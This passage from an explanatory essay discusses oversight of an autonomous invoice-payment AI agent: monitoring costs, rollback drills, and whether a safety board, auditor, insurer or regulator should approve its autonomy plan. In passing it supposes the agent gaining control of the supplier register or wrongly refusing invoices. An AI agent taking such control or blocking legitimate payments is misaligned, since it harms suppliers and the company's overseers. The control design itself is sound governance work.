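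The company can reduce this risk by keeping a second trained employee and practicing a rollback every few months. It could also return only step C to the clerk if steps A and B are still working well. These precautions and the monitoring cost money. The auditor's 180 checks a month take 15 hours, about a third of the time saved. Hydari and colleagues call the recurring cost of keeping an agent within acceptable bounds a "stochastic tax". A plan that omits this cost will overstate the savings from autonomy.

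### Who could approve a plan?

Most agents have no regulator like the FDA to authorize and enforce a plan. A company can still write its own plan, but it needs someone who can reject the plan or enforce it once it is approved.

A safety board inside the company is the easiest to set up. Its members would know how the payment process works and could respond quickly to a problem. But they would also work for the company that benefits from each increase in the agent's autonomy, so the board should be able to stop the agent without permission from the managers who run it.

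An outside auditor would be more independent. The auditor could confirm that the company fixed the acceptance criteria before the test, inspect failed attempts and choose the monthly samples. The auditor should not help write the plan, because that would give them a reason to defend it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests an outside check for a related case, in which a third party would review and approve a proposed transfer of permissions when an agent is not qualified to judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

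An insurer has money at stake, so it could refuse to cover payments above $2,000, or losses that occur after the agent gains control of the supplier register. It could also pool evidence from many customers. If 100 similar companies each contributed 200 invoices a month, they would reach 3,000 cases in less than a week. But if they all used the same model, a flaw in it could cause losses at all of them at once. An insurer would also pay less attention to harms outside the policy, such as harm to a small supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly refuses.

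A sector regulator could make a plan compulsory and order a company to stop using an agent. This is most realistic where a regulator already supervises the work, as in banking or medicine. Creating a new agency to approve $200 payments would make little sense. For the invoice agent, it would be more practical for the risk staff to write the plan, an auditor to check the evidence and the insurer to make the outer limits a condition of cover, so that the company would risk losing cover if it exceeded them.
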